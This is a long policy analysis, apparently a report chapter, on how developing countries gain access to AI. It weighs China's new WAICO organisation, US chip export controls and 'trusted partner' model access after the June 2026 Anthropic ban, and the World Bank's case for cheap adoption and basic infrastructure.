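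A supplier's government can benefit from this dependence without threatening anyone. A finance minister whose tax office runs on a foreign model knows that the service depends on another government's permission, and may think about that before the next vote at the UN. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 made the worry more concrete. Only control addresses this worry, though money might settle a debt and training might help a country catch up.

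### A new organisation in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest institution to take up these arguments. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. President Xi Jinping presented the organization the next day as a response to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

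The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and steers AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a body of mostly post-Soviet states, reports in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that WAICO is to widen access to AI technologies and services, harmonise technical standards, make different systems work together and support open-source software. Its first priority is to build countries' capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation, according to Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). It is also supposed to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it.

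More countries joined quickly. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). On 6 November China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, but he was still speaking of preparations to get the organisation running (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). Even so, fewer than a third of the Group of 77's members can have signed, and some signatories, such as Russia and Belarus, don't belong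 to the Group.

On paper, WAICO's voting rules favour small states more than those of the International Atomic Energy Agency do. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, WAICO has only a Council and a Secretariat, so there is no smaller board with seats reserved for the most advanced countries. The Council makes decisions in plenary sessions, which at least two-thirds of the members must attend. It seeks consensus first, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision. If all 38 signatories become members, a session will need 26 of them. With only 26 present, 18 votes, fewer than half the membership, could carry a decision even if China opposed it.

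The members' votes will matter less if China supplies most of what the organisation offers. Xinhua's summary of the agreement covers purposes, functions, structure, voting and membership, but does not mention a fund or members' contributions. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest pledge so far, in which Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with the African Union and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. That is 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each member of the Group of 77. Eight well-trained people could do a lot for a small country's AI regulator, but they would not close the divide that the Group described in Geneva.

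Critics see WAICO mainly as a means of spreading Chinese influence. One contributor to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, argues that Beijing built WAICO to "normalize" an alternative to rights-based AI governance. The same contributor calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far, and another doubts that norm-setting is the right place to start in understanding WAICO. Graylin and colleagues also describe a suspicion that WAICO will set standards and lock countries into Chinese technology before the UN can agree on anything binding.

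WAICO's members reply that it gives them a part in making the rules. The RCC, six of whose members were founders of WAICO, expects rules that take into account countries still building their digital capacity as well as advanced ones. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that he appreciated China's leadership and that WAICO could become a leading institution. At the same event, António Guterres said every nation "needs a seat at the table". The official Chinese account of lock-in is that members remain free to work with third parties and that joining will not unnecessarily constrain their AI development.

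Graylin, a contributor to the Shanghai report, thinks the critics are right about China's intentions but that the programme closely matches the UN's aims. This seems a fair reading of the plans. But the members' reply only partly addresses the charge about lock-in. Once a country has adopted its supplier's standards and trained its engineers on the supplier's systems, it can find switching too expensive even if it is free to buy elsewhere.

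### When help creates dependence

Any generous supplier raises the same difficulty. Suppose a foreign company gives an agriculture ministry five years' free use of an AI service that identifies crop diseases from photographs. The ministry closes its telephone advice line, trains its field officers to use the service and stores millions of photographs on the company's servers. When the five years end, the company can raise the price, or its government can ask for something unrelated, such as fishing rights. The ministry is less able to refuse than it was before the gift, because it no longer has the advice line. But if it had refused the gift, farmers would have missed five years of better harvests.

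Donors have often used aid in this way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention the "conditionalities and distortions" of development aid as a reason to share technology rather than send money. They cite the economists Alberto Alesina and David Dollar, who found in 2000 that political and strategic considerations influenced where aid went as much as recipients' needs and policies did. But sharing technology has the same problem if the giver has to keep supplying it.

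Some gifts give the donor less leverage over the recipient. In 1959 a Volvo engineer, Nils Bohlin, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. Volvo could not later have used the design to pressure them, because they were making their own belts. Published research and trained people are similar, and so are open weights, up to a point. But the two civil society networks observe that even open-source models often depend on proprietary infrastructure for hosting. A ministry with its own copy of a model may still need a foreign cloud company to run it.

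Most of the safeguards that recipients and their advocates propose would make recipients less dependent on any one supplier. The South Centre wants national control of data, systems that work with one another, and open-source AI to prevent "lock-in to any single tech ecosystem". The civil society networks want "a global facility for public compute", a network of research centres with a central hub that researchers from developing countries could use. Donors could also pool their money in a body such as the proposed UN Global Fund for AI, so that no single donor could cut a country off, although they could still give too little in total.

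None of this obliges a supplier to keep supplying. The South Centre wants technology transfer "mandated", but no international body has the power to mandate it. Neither the South Centre nor the Group of 77 asked in Geneva for the terms that a careful business customer would want, such as notice before a service ends and the right to move its data elsewhere. Bioni and colleagues' proposal for enforceable guarantees of durable access comes closer to creating such an obligation, but the G7 governments would have to agree to limit their own leverage.

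Supporters also disagree about whether all conditions on access are objectionable. The Group of 77 speaks for governments and insists on "full respect for national sovereignty". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that the claim to access belongs to individuals and that human rights limit how anyone may use the technology. They would restrict uses that help authoritarian states watch their citizens. The civil society networks want a worldwide moratorium on selling and using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as spyware and social scoring. The moratorium would bind governments in the South too. If access is owed to people, a supplier can refuse surveillance software to a repressive government without denying that government anything it had a right to. Governments resist this reasoning partly because suppliers could use it to excuse conditions that mainly serve themselves.

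### Safety as seen by recipients

Those who argue from fairness and self-determination mostly don't see safety rules as a condition of access, and some give safety a lower priority. Graylin reports that governments prioritised capacity-building in their submissions to the Geneva Dialogue, while most non-government groups put safety first. The Group of 77 called for AI that is "safe, secure, trustworthy", and named transparency, human oversight and protection against bias among the essentials. But it did not mention stolen model weights, biological weapons or loss of human control, the dangers that the designs for an "IAEA for AI" are meant to prevent.

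Developing countries have safety concerns of their own. The Group's list covers the harms that a government would meet first when it uses a foreign system on its own citizens, such as a welfare program that wrongly rejects claims. The civil society networks go further and want AI innovation to follow the precautionary principle, which calls for protective action before the proof of harm is complete. They consider AI acceptable only if people are protected from its harms. They count the exploitation of workers and damage to the environment among those harms, which few safety researchers at frontier companies would do.

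WAICO's founding agreement also promises safe AI, but Graylin found that regulators in China, WAICO's largest sponsor, use the term mainly to mean information security and control of content. They pay less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai nevertheless supported an international standard for safety evaluations, similar to the IAEA's and possibly linked to the UN.

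The Group of 77 said that safety principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that every country can apply them, which makes the means of ensuring safety something else for richer countries to share. The South Centre wants developing countries to help set safety standards and to have institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems". A health ministry with such an institution could check a foreign diagnostic model on its own patients before buying it, instead of relying on assurances from the seller or the seller's government.

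## The case for controlled exports to chosen partners

American officials oppose both an international agency that would decide who may buy advanced chips and a duty to share them. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. He instead offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. On this view, governments whose companies make the strongest chips and models should choose who gets them. They would keep the technology from rivals, and the chosen countries would get better systems than any international pool is likely to offer.

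### From chip controls to the Diffusion Rule

The main instrument is the export licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, can require anyone to obtain before sending certain goods abroad. BIS announced its first broad controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later (BIS, 2023). The long-term aim has been to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute needed for frontier models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls apply to Chinese companies abroad as well as to China, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence too.

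But a company that cannot import chips can still rent them. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, wrote in 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had "unfettered access" to AI chips outside China through cloud companies. It counted about three gigawatts of data centres being built in Malaysia alone, over a hundred times the power of the data centre where Meta trained Llama 3.

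In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to close this gap with a global rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, all of them rich, could import chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Most developing countries were in the middle tier, which capped each country's chip imports through 2027.

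BIS set the ceiling at 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has a TPP of nearly 16,000, so the ceiling was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

The middle-income country that wanted 20,000 chips for a national data centre would have used up 40% of its allowance by buying H100s. Nvidia's next generation scores about 36,000 per chip, so buying 20,000 of those would have used up about 90%. The country's banks, telephone companies and start-ups would have had to share the rest until the end of 2027. Only orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards the allowance.

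The Diffusion Rule left a developing country fairly free to use American chips in an American company's data centre, but much less free to own them. A big American cloud company could get a general authorisation to build abroad, as long as it put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the top tier. A local company could apply for its own authorisation, but Hogan Lovells, another law firm, noted that holders would have to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026.

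Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and American allies. TechNode Global reported that MIDF, a Malaysian investment research house, thought this was good news for the technology giants, which could now plan more capacity in Malaysia.

### Selling the whole system

The administration itself chose to sell more, and in July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and the government helps to promote and finance them. A ministry that buys the whole package has little reason to write its own technical standards. CSIS describes the order's objective as worldwide adoption of American technologies,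 standards and governance models.

Chinese companies were already selling this way. In *Reading between the lines*, the Atlantic Council's collection of expert comments on the American and Chinese AI plans, Kenton Thibaut describes Huawei's "AI in a Box", which often comes with financial incentives and training. Thibaut welcomes the American decision to compete, but argues that the Chinese offers succeed because years of diplomacy support them, while the State Department was facing deep staff cuts. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the department started a programme in August 2026 to speed up this trade. The programme is part of Pax Silica, a group of countries that the United States has convened to reduce their reliance on China.

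Some partners have also had easier access to chips. The US Commerce Department relaxed its export controls for the United Arab Emirates on 10 July 2026, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

### The chip rules of November 2026

The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, which it says the government "never enforced". The control on model weights and the national ceilings are gone.

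BIS has replaced them with a control on renting compute. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" volume of compute to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, or less than a twentieth of the number Meta used for Llama 3. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's compute across several sites. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt. Operators who were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

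BIS has also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need a licence for any advanced chips. It considers chips sold there unusually likely to end up with someone who is not allowed to have them. All but Singapore are middle-income countries. The Commerce Secretary can add more, and BIS says it will consider penalties, including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion.

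American companies in the five countries are exempt, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. If the country that wanted 20,000 chips were Brazil, its government would need a licence to equip its own data centre, but Amazon or Microsoft could equip a data centre next door without a licence. The hospitals might not care who owned the data centre that handled their requests, but a government that wanted its tax office to run on computers it controlled would.

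Countries outside these five and the older restricted groups are much better off than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule, because they can buy as many chips as they can afford. The new rules mainly concern who uses the chips. They give developing countries a reason to turn away Chinese customers and put a heavier burden on the countries that have attracted the most data centres.

### "Trusted partners" at Evian

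In June 2026 the United States applied the same idea to finished systems. The Commerce Department feared that hostile users could get round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred all foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) explains that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Mythos is good at finding flaws in computer code. *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (The Nightly, 2026) reports that selected organisations in "more than 15 countries", including some in health care, power and water, had been using it to check their systems.

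Three days after the order, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites diplomats who said that delegates had raised a possible exemption from the ban with Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, around the opening dinner. It would give a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to the leading American models. They could use the models to strengthen their cyber-defences, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

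The diplomats did not say how anyone would qualify. President Macron, the host, gave the best clue at his closing press conference, where he described a planned "platform" on which democracies would set common standards and keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes, with ministers due to finish the work in September (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). The United Arab Emirates would not qualify by that test, but the Commerce Department eased chip controls for it about three weeks later. American officials seem to care more about whether a partner keeps the technology away from China than about how it governs itself.

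The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) goes a little too far in stating that the Global South "was not consulted" on the scheme, since Macron said that the leaders of India, Kenya, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea took part in the last day's discussion of AI. But the talks about exemptions took place on the sidelines, mainly with Lutnick. None of the five countries is low-income, and China did not attend.

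Fortune (2026) reported that a Commerce Department letter on 26 June allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove describes these first partners as more than 100 companies and federal agencies in the United States. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

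The government kept its influence over who gets new models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the latest frontier models. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. By autumn there was a "trusted partner" programme for early access, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies competing to join it without knowing how it worked. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in October that the administration still had not published its framework, and that it was unclear whether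 companies could share models with foreign governments. A health minister in Nairobi or Jakarta who wanted to become a trusted partner therefore still had no public rules to follow four months after Evian.

### What control can achieve

The security case for these controls is serious. BIS worries that advanced chips could train models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage. A data centre's customers can change long after the chips arrive, so a single check at the border is not enough. A supplier that can keep checking can also safely sell more. Without a control on renting out the chips, officials who worried about Chinese customers in Malaysia would have had a stronger argument for refusing to sell Malaysia any.

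Choosing partners also lets a government act quickly, because it does not have to persuade 190 others to agree on safeguards or wait for an agency to hire inspectors. It can release a risky model to the people who run hospitals and power stations before everyone else. It can also reward countries that cooperate, as happened with the Emirates in July. The benefits may then reach other countries, for example through the lab that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced for Nairobi.

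Exports can also spread standards. If many governments use American systems, they adopt the security practices built into those systems without negotiating a treaty. This could benefit a small country that has no staff to write its own standards.

But the case depends heavily on what the leading state means by safety. Kratsios dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation" in his Security Council remarks, according to CSIS. The November rules are meant to keep chips away from American adversaries, and they do not require the risk assessments or safety tests that Belfield's agency would. A Brazilian company with a licence could therefore train a dangerous model without breaking them. In terms of the dual mandate, controlled exports offer some access and a good deal of security, but little protection against accidents or loss of control.

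The scheme also has a political drawback for the chosen countries. Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that it ranks even close allies, since some may get broader access than others, and that this power to rank gives Washington new leverage. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, concluded that countries need to "build out and diversify". If Canada feels exposed, countries with less money and less influence in Washington have more reason to feel that way.

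### China's offer

China's government presents itself as a supplier that does not choose among partners. In Geneva in July 2026, Chinese officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and other countries how open-source AI could help their economies. Semafor calls the strategy "token diplomacy", after the small units of text that companies use to measure and sell a model's work. China has built ports and railways abroad, and it now also offers free models, cheap services and training. A week after the Geneva event, Xi Jinping spoke against "placing one country's security over that of others" in Shanghai, where WAICO had just been founded.

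Nobody can take back open weights, which gives them a clear advantage over access that the Commerce Department can suspend at short notice. Even so, Semafor reports that many officials in Geneva were wary of models whose makers have not disclosed their training data and whose answers follow Beijing's line on sensitive subjects. The China analyst Samm Sacks replies that users can change such restrictions because the weights are open. A US State Department spokesperson predicted "dependency on Chinese infrastructure", but the American export programme would create a similar dependency on American infrastructure.

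On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover a company that installs a restricted model overseas, but not one that offers it through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

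Developing countries could therefore keep the Chinese models they have already downloaded and go on using the cheap online services. Their access to the next generation is less certain, because the exemption covers only what is already public and the Chinese government would gain a say over whether stronger models are released. American policy has a similar exception. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that open-weight models from American companies are exempt from the administration's voluntary safety review. Both governments are tightening control over the most advanced closed technology while leaving open models fairly free, perhaps because each wants foreign developers to build on its models.

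The two countries can still agree to a common statement. On 2 September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, the group of large rich and developing economies, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies. China, India, the European Union and Japan took part. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that the ministers agreed on pro-innovation policy, workforce development, intellectual property, standards, and investment in the supply chains behind AI. It presents the statement as the start of an American answer to WAICO, which is hard to reconcile with China joining the consensus. Investment in supply chains might help a country that mines copper or assembles servers, but agreement on these five subjects does not determine who may buy the strongest chips or use the strongest models.

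### Do excluded countries turn to the rival?

Critics have long warned that export controls drive customers away. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the Diffusion Rule would hurt countries whose AI plans depended on getting more compute, such as India, Indonesia and Malaysia, the last of which was on track to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. The paper said these countries would then help build a China-led "alternate AI stack", the outcome the rule was meant to prevent.

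Nobody can test that prediction directly, because the government never enforced the rule. The closest test is the June order against Anthropic's models, which lasted less than three weeks. Semafor reports that countries were already looking for independence from American technology and that the order added to this shift. But countries that want such independence do not necessarily move to Chinese technology. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese loans, yet Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the country's ICT commission, says that "America leads the pack" and is developing a sovereign system on which start-ups can use American or Chinese models. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

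So far, the controls seem to encourage countries to keep both American and Chinese suppliers more than to switch to China. The United States still loses some of the influence it hopes to gain, since a government with a working Chinese model on its own computers has less to fear from an American refusal to supply it. This loss is probably smaller for chips, because a downloaded model still needs chips to run.

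### Rules that nobody can plan on

A data centre takes years to build and pay for, and American policy has changed much faster. In January 2025 Malaysia faced a ceiling on its chip imports, which was gone by May. By July there was talk of new restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, which MIDF expected to have limited effect. In November 2026 both countries went on the licence list.

Policy towards China moved the other way for part of this time. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100, and introduced case-by-case review. Ten months later a Brazilian university needed a licence too, and officials in Brasília might reasonably have questioned how much Brazil gained from being a friendly country.

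Of these reversals, only the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule followed a change of president. The same administration imposed the June ban, lifted it, rewarded the Emirates and wrote the November rules. A buyer therefore could not protect itself by waiting for the next election. It would need a promise that licences will last as long as the equipment, but officials would be reluctant to give one, because their power to refuse the next shipment makes partners careful about their customers. BIS is taking comments on the November rules until 19 January 2027 and may revise them again after that.

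## The case for markets and basic infrastructure first

Changes in American licensing matter most to a government that wants its own advanced chips or the newest models. A shopkeeper who wants help writing to a supplier can use a free chatbot on a phone. Those who would put markets and basic infrastructure first expect companies to reach most people this way without a treaty or an alliance, since the companies want customers and the cost of serving them keeps falling. They think the main obstacles for poor countries are unreliable electricity, patchy internet, weak schools and rules that make it hard to run a business, and they would spend public money on fixing these before spending it on special access to frontier AI.

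### How fast prices are falling

The best evidence on AI prices comes from Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch took five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that this price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. The cost of sequencing DNA fell only about one-fourth as fast.

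Tabarrok (2026) gives an example of falling AI prices in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science test correctly, at about 30 cents a question. In mid-2026, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, got roughly the same score at 0.04 cents a question.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work in which the rate varied from about threefold on one mathematics test to more than twentyfold on another. Even if prices fell only fivefold a year, work that costs $100 today would cost less than a dollar in three years.

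These figures describe the cost of reaching a fixed standard. Epoch did not measure the average price customers pay, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out. According to *The Price of Progress*, much of the recent progress on benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run. A school that is happy with last year's performance pays far less than before, but a company that always wants the best model may not save anything.

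The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, its first full assessment of what AI means for low- and middle-income countries, explains that buyers there benefit because the leading companies have already paid to train their models, so each extra user costs them little. Competition from open-weight models also pushes these companies to keep prices down.

### What a subscription costs

People who pay for AI by the month don't automatically benefit as the cost of each question falls. A chatbot subscription commonly costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. That would be 21% of the average income in a country at the World Bank's 2023 ceiling for low-income countries, $1,145 per person. At the upper limit for developing countries, $14,005, it would be 1.7%.

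Companies have started to charge less in some poorer markets. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India, ChatGPT Go, at 399 rupees a month (about $4.60 at the time). India is a lower-middle-income country, but the price gives an idea of what a discount could do elsewhere.

| Way of paying | Cost per year | Share of $1,145 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard subscription at $20 a month | $240 | 21% |
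| Discounted plan at $4.60 a month | $55 | 5% |
| 20 questions a day at Luna's price | $3 | 0.3% |
| Free version | $0 | 0% |

At o3's price in January 2025, 20 questions a day would have cost $2,190 a year, nearly twice the average income. The $3 covers only the model. Somebody still has to build an app around it, and the user needs a phone, electricity and mobile data. Free versions have the same extra costs, and companies usually limit their use.

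Charging less in poorer countries can be good business. If serving another user costs the company very little, $4.60 from a customer who would never pay $20 is mostly profit. The discount works only while customers in rich countries cannot easily buy the cheap version, and it will not reach people who can't pay even the cost of the computing they use. Clare, Manning and Dennis count region-based pricing as a form of benefit-sharing, but a company that profits from it needs no international agreement to offer it.

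### Who uses AI so far

AI has spread much faster than earlier technologies. The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within six months half its traffic came from middle-income countries. By 2025 people in developing countries made up most of the users of four leading chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek), but those countries are also home to 6.8 billion people, more than four-fifths of humanity.

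Microsoft publishes the most regular figures on AI use per head, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), the early 2026 figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the latest from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September release.

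| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

AI use grew by about a quarter in both the North and the South over the whole period, and the North's rate stayed at just under 1.8 times the South's. Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, which is correct in percentage points.

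Microsoft bases the estimates on anonymous data from its own platforms, adjusted for differences between countries in the devices people use. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is weaker in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also counts a person who asked one question in three months the same as one who works with AI all day, so it probably understates the gap in how much people get out of AI.

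The poorest countries are also further behind than the averages suggest. The World Bank reports that by April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These figures leave out people who use only other chatbots. But they cover only people who were already online, and ChatGPT has a free version, so neither a lack of internet access nor the subscription price can explain the difference.

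Language may partly explain why some countries use AI less. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. It also estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, which it lists as electricity, connectivity and computing.

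The rankings somewhat support the view that these foundations matter more than being close to frontier companies. The United States has the most frontier companies, yet it ranked 21st in the second quarter of 2026, with 33.0% of working-age people using AI. Singapore, which has good infrastructure and schools but no leading frontier company, reached 64.3%.

### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank advises developing countries to adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local conditions, and only later try to advance the frontier. It thinks few countries will manage the last step, because the biggest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, said developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI (*AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak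 Growth*, 2026).

In 2024, 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity, 68% had no consistent internet access, and 89% of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. The Bank wants governments to provide power and internet connections in remote areas where companies are unlikely to invest, cut taxes on cheap smartphones, and tell businesses which AI tools work and what they cost. It recommends starting with voluntary industry standards and applying existing laws where the standards fall short, so that governments with little regulatory capacity don't have to write a comprehensive AI law first.

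Adapting AI tools matters because imported ones often suit local conditions poorly. A tool in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because it had been trained on medical practice in rich countries. Another tool, which screens for an eye complication of diabetes, rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. A frontier model provided free could have the same problem.

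The Bank's most encouraging example is Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at about $5 per pupil. A $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, which would cover about 48 pupils.

Some evidence also suggests that small businesses can catch up quickly. In a survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of those with 5 to 19 workers had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter of similar firms in the United States. Firms that did not use AI most often cited a lack of knowledge or the cost. But the survey covered only registered firms with at least five workers, and more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

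Having an AI tool does not guarantee a benefit either. An AI adviser on WhatsApp helped only those small business owners in Kenya who were already doing well and were better at choosing which advice to follow. The Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on the use of AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. A health ministry deciding between an AI tool and more nurses therefore has little evidence to guide it.

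The Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in developing countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could make people more productive in a further 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. Yet in the most optimistic scenario the Bank cites, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing countries. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the gap in expected productivity gains to wider adoption in advanced economies. If AI keeps spreading at its present rate, developing countries would gain, but much less than rich countries.

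### The case against buying into the race

The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026), by David Grigorian, argues against costly government attempts to speed up progress by subsidising data centres or a national AI company. Public debt is already high across much of the developing world, and governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly. Grigorian thinks they would do better to improve governance and create conditions in which businesses can use AI productively.

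A subsidy for a data centre appears in the budget, but a tax holiday or a promise of cheap electricity may not, and the state can go on paying for either long after the centre opens. A grant for school internet connections is easier to measure and to stop.

In *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026), the Washington think tank New America also looks beyond the technology itself, studying empirically what inhibits and promotes AI adoption in the Global South. Its focus is on whether people in a country can use a capable model, rather than whether the country can obtain one. A government could win every concession that the Group of 77 asked for in Geneva and still have clinics without enough electricity to keep a tablet charged.

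### Where last year's model falls short

A child learning fractions does not need this year's best model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. A school or clinic with one good computer could therefore run a model nearly as good as last year's best. For most of its work, local-language data and trained staff would probably help more than another year of progress at the frontier.

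The World Bank accepts that using outdated models is most worrying in cyber defence and fraud detection. A bank in Lagos, for example, has to withstand attackers who may be using the newest models.

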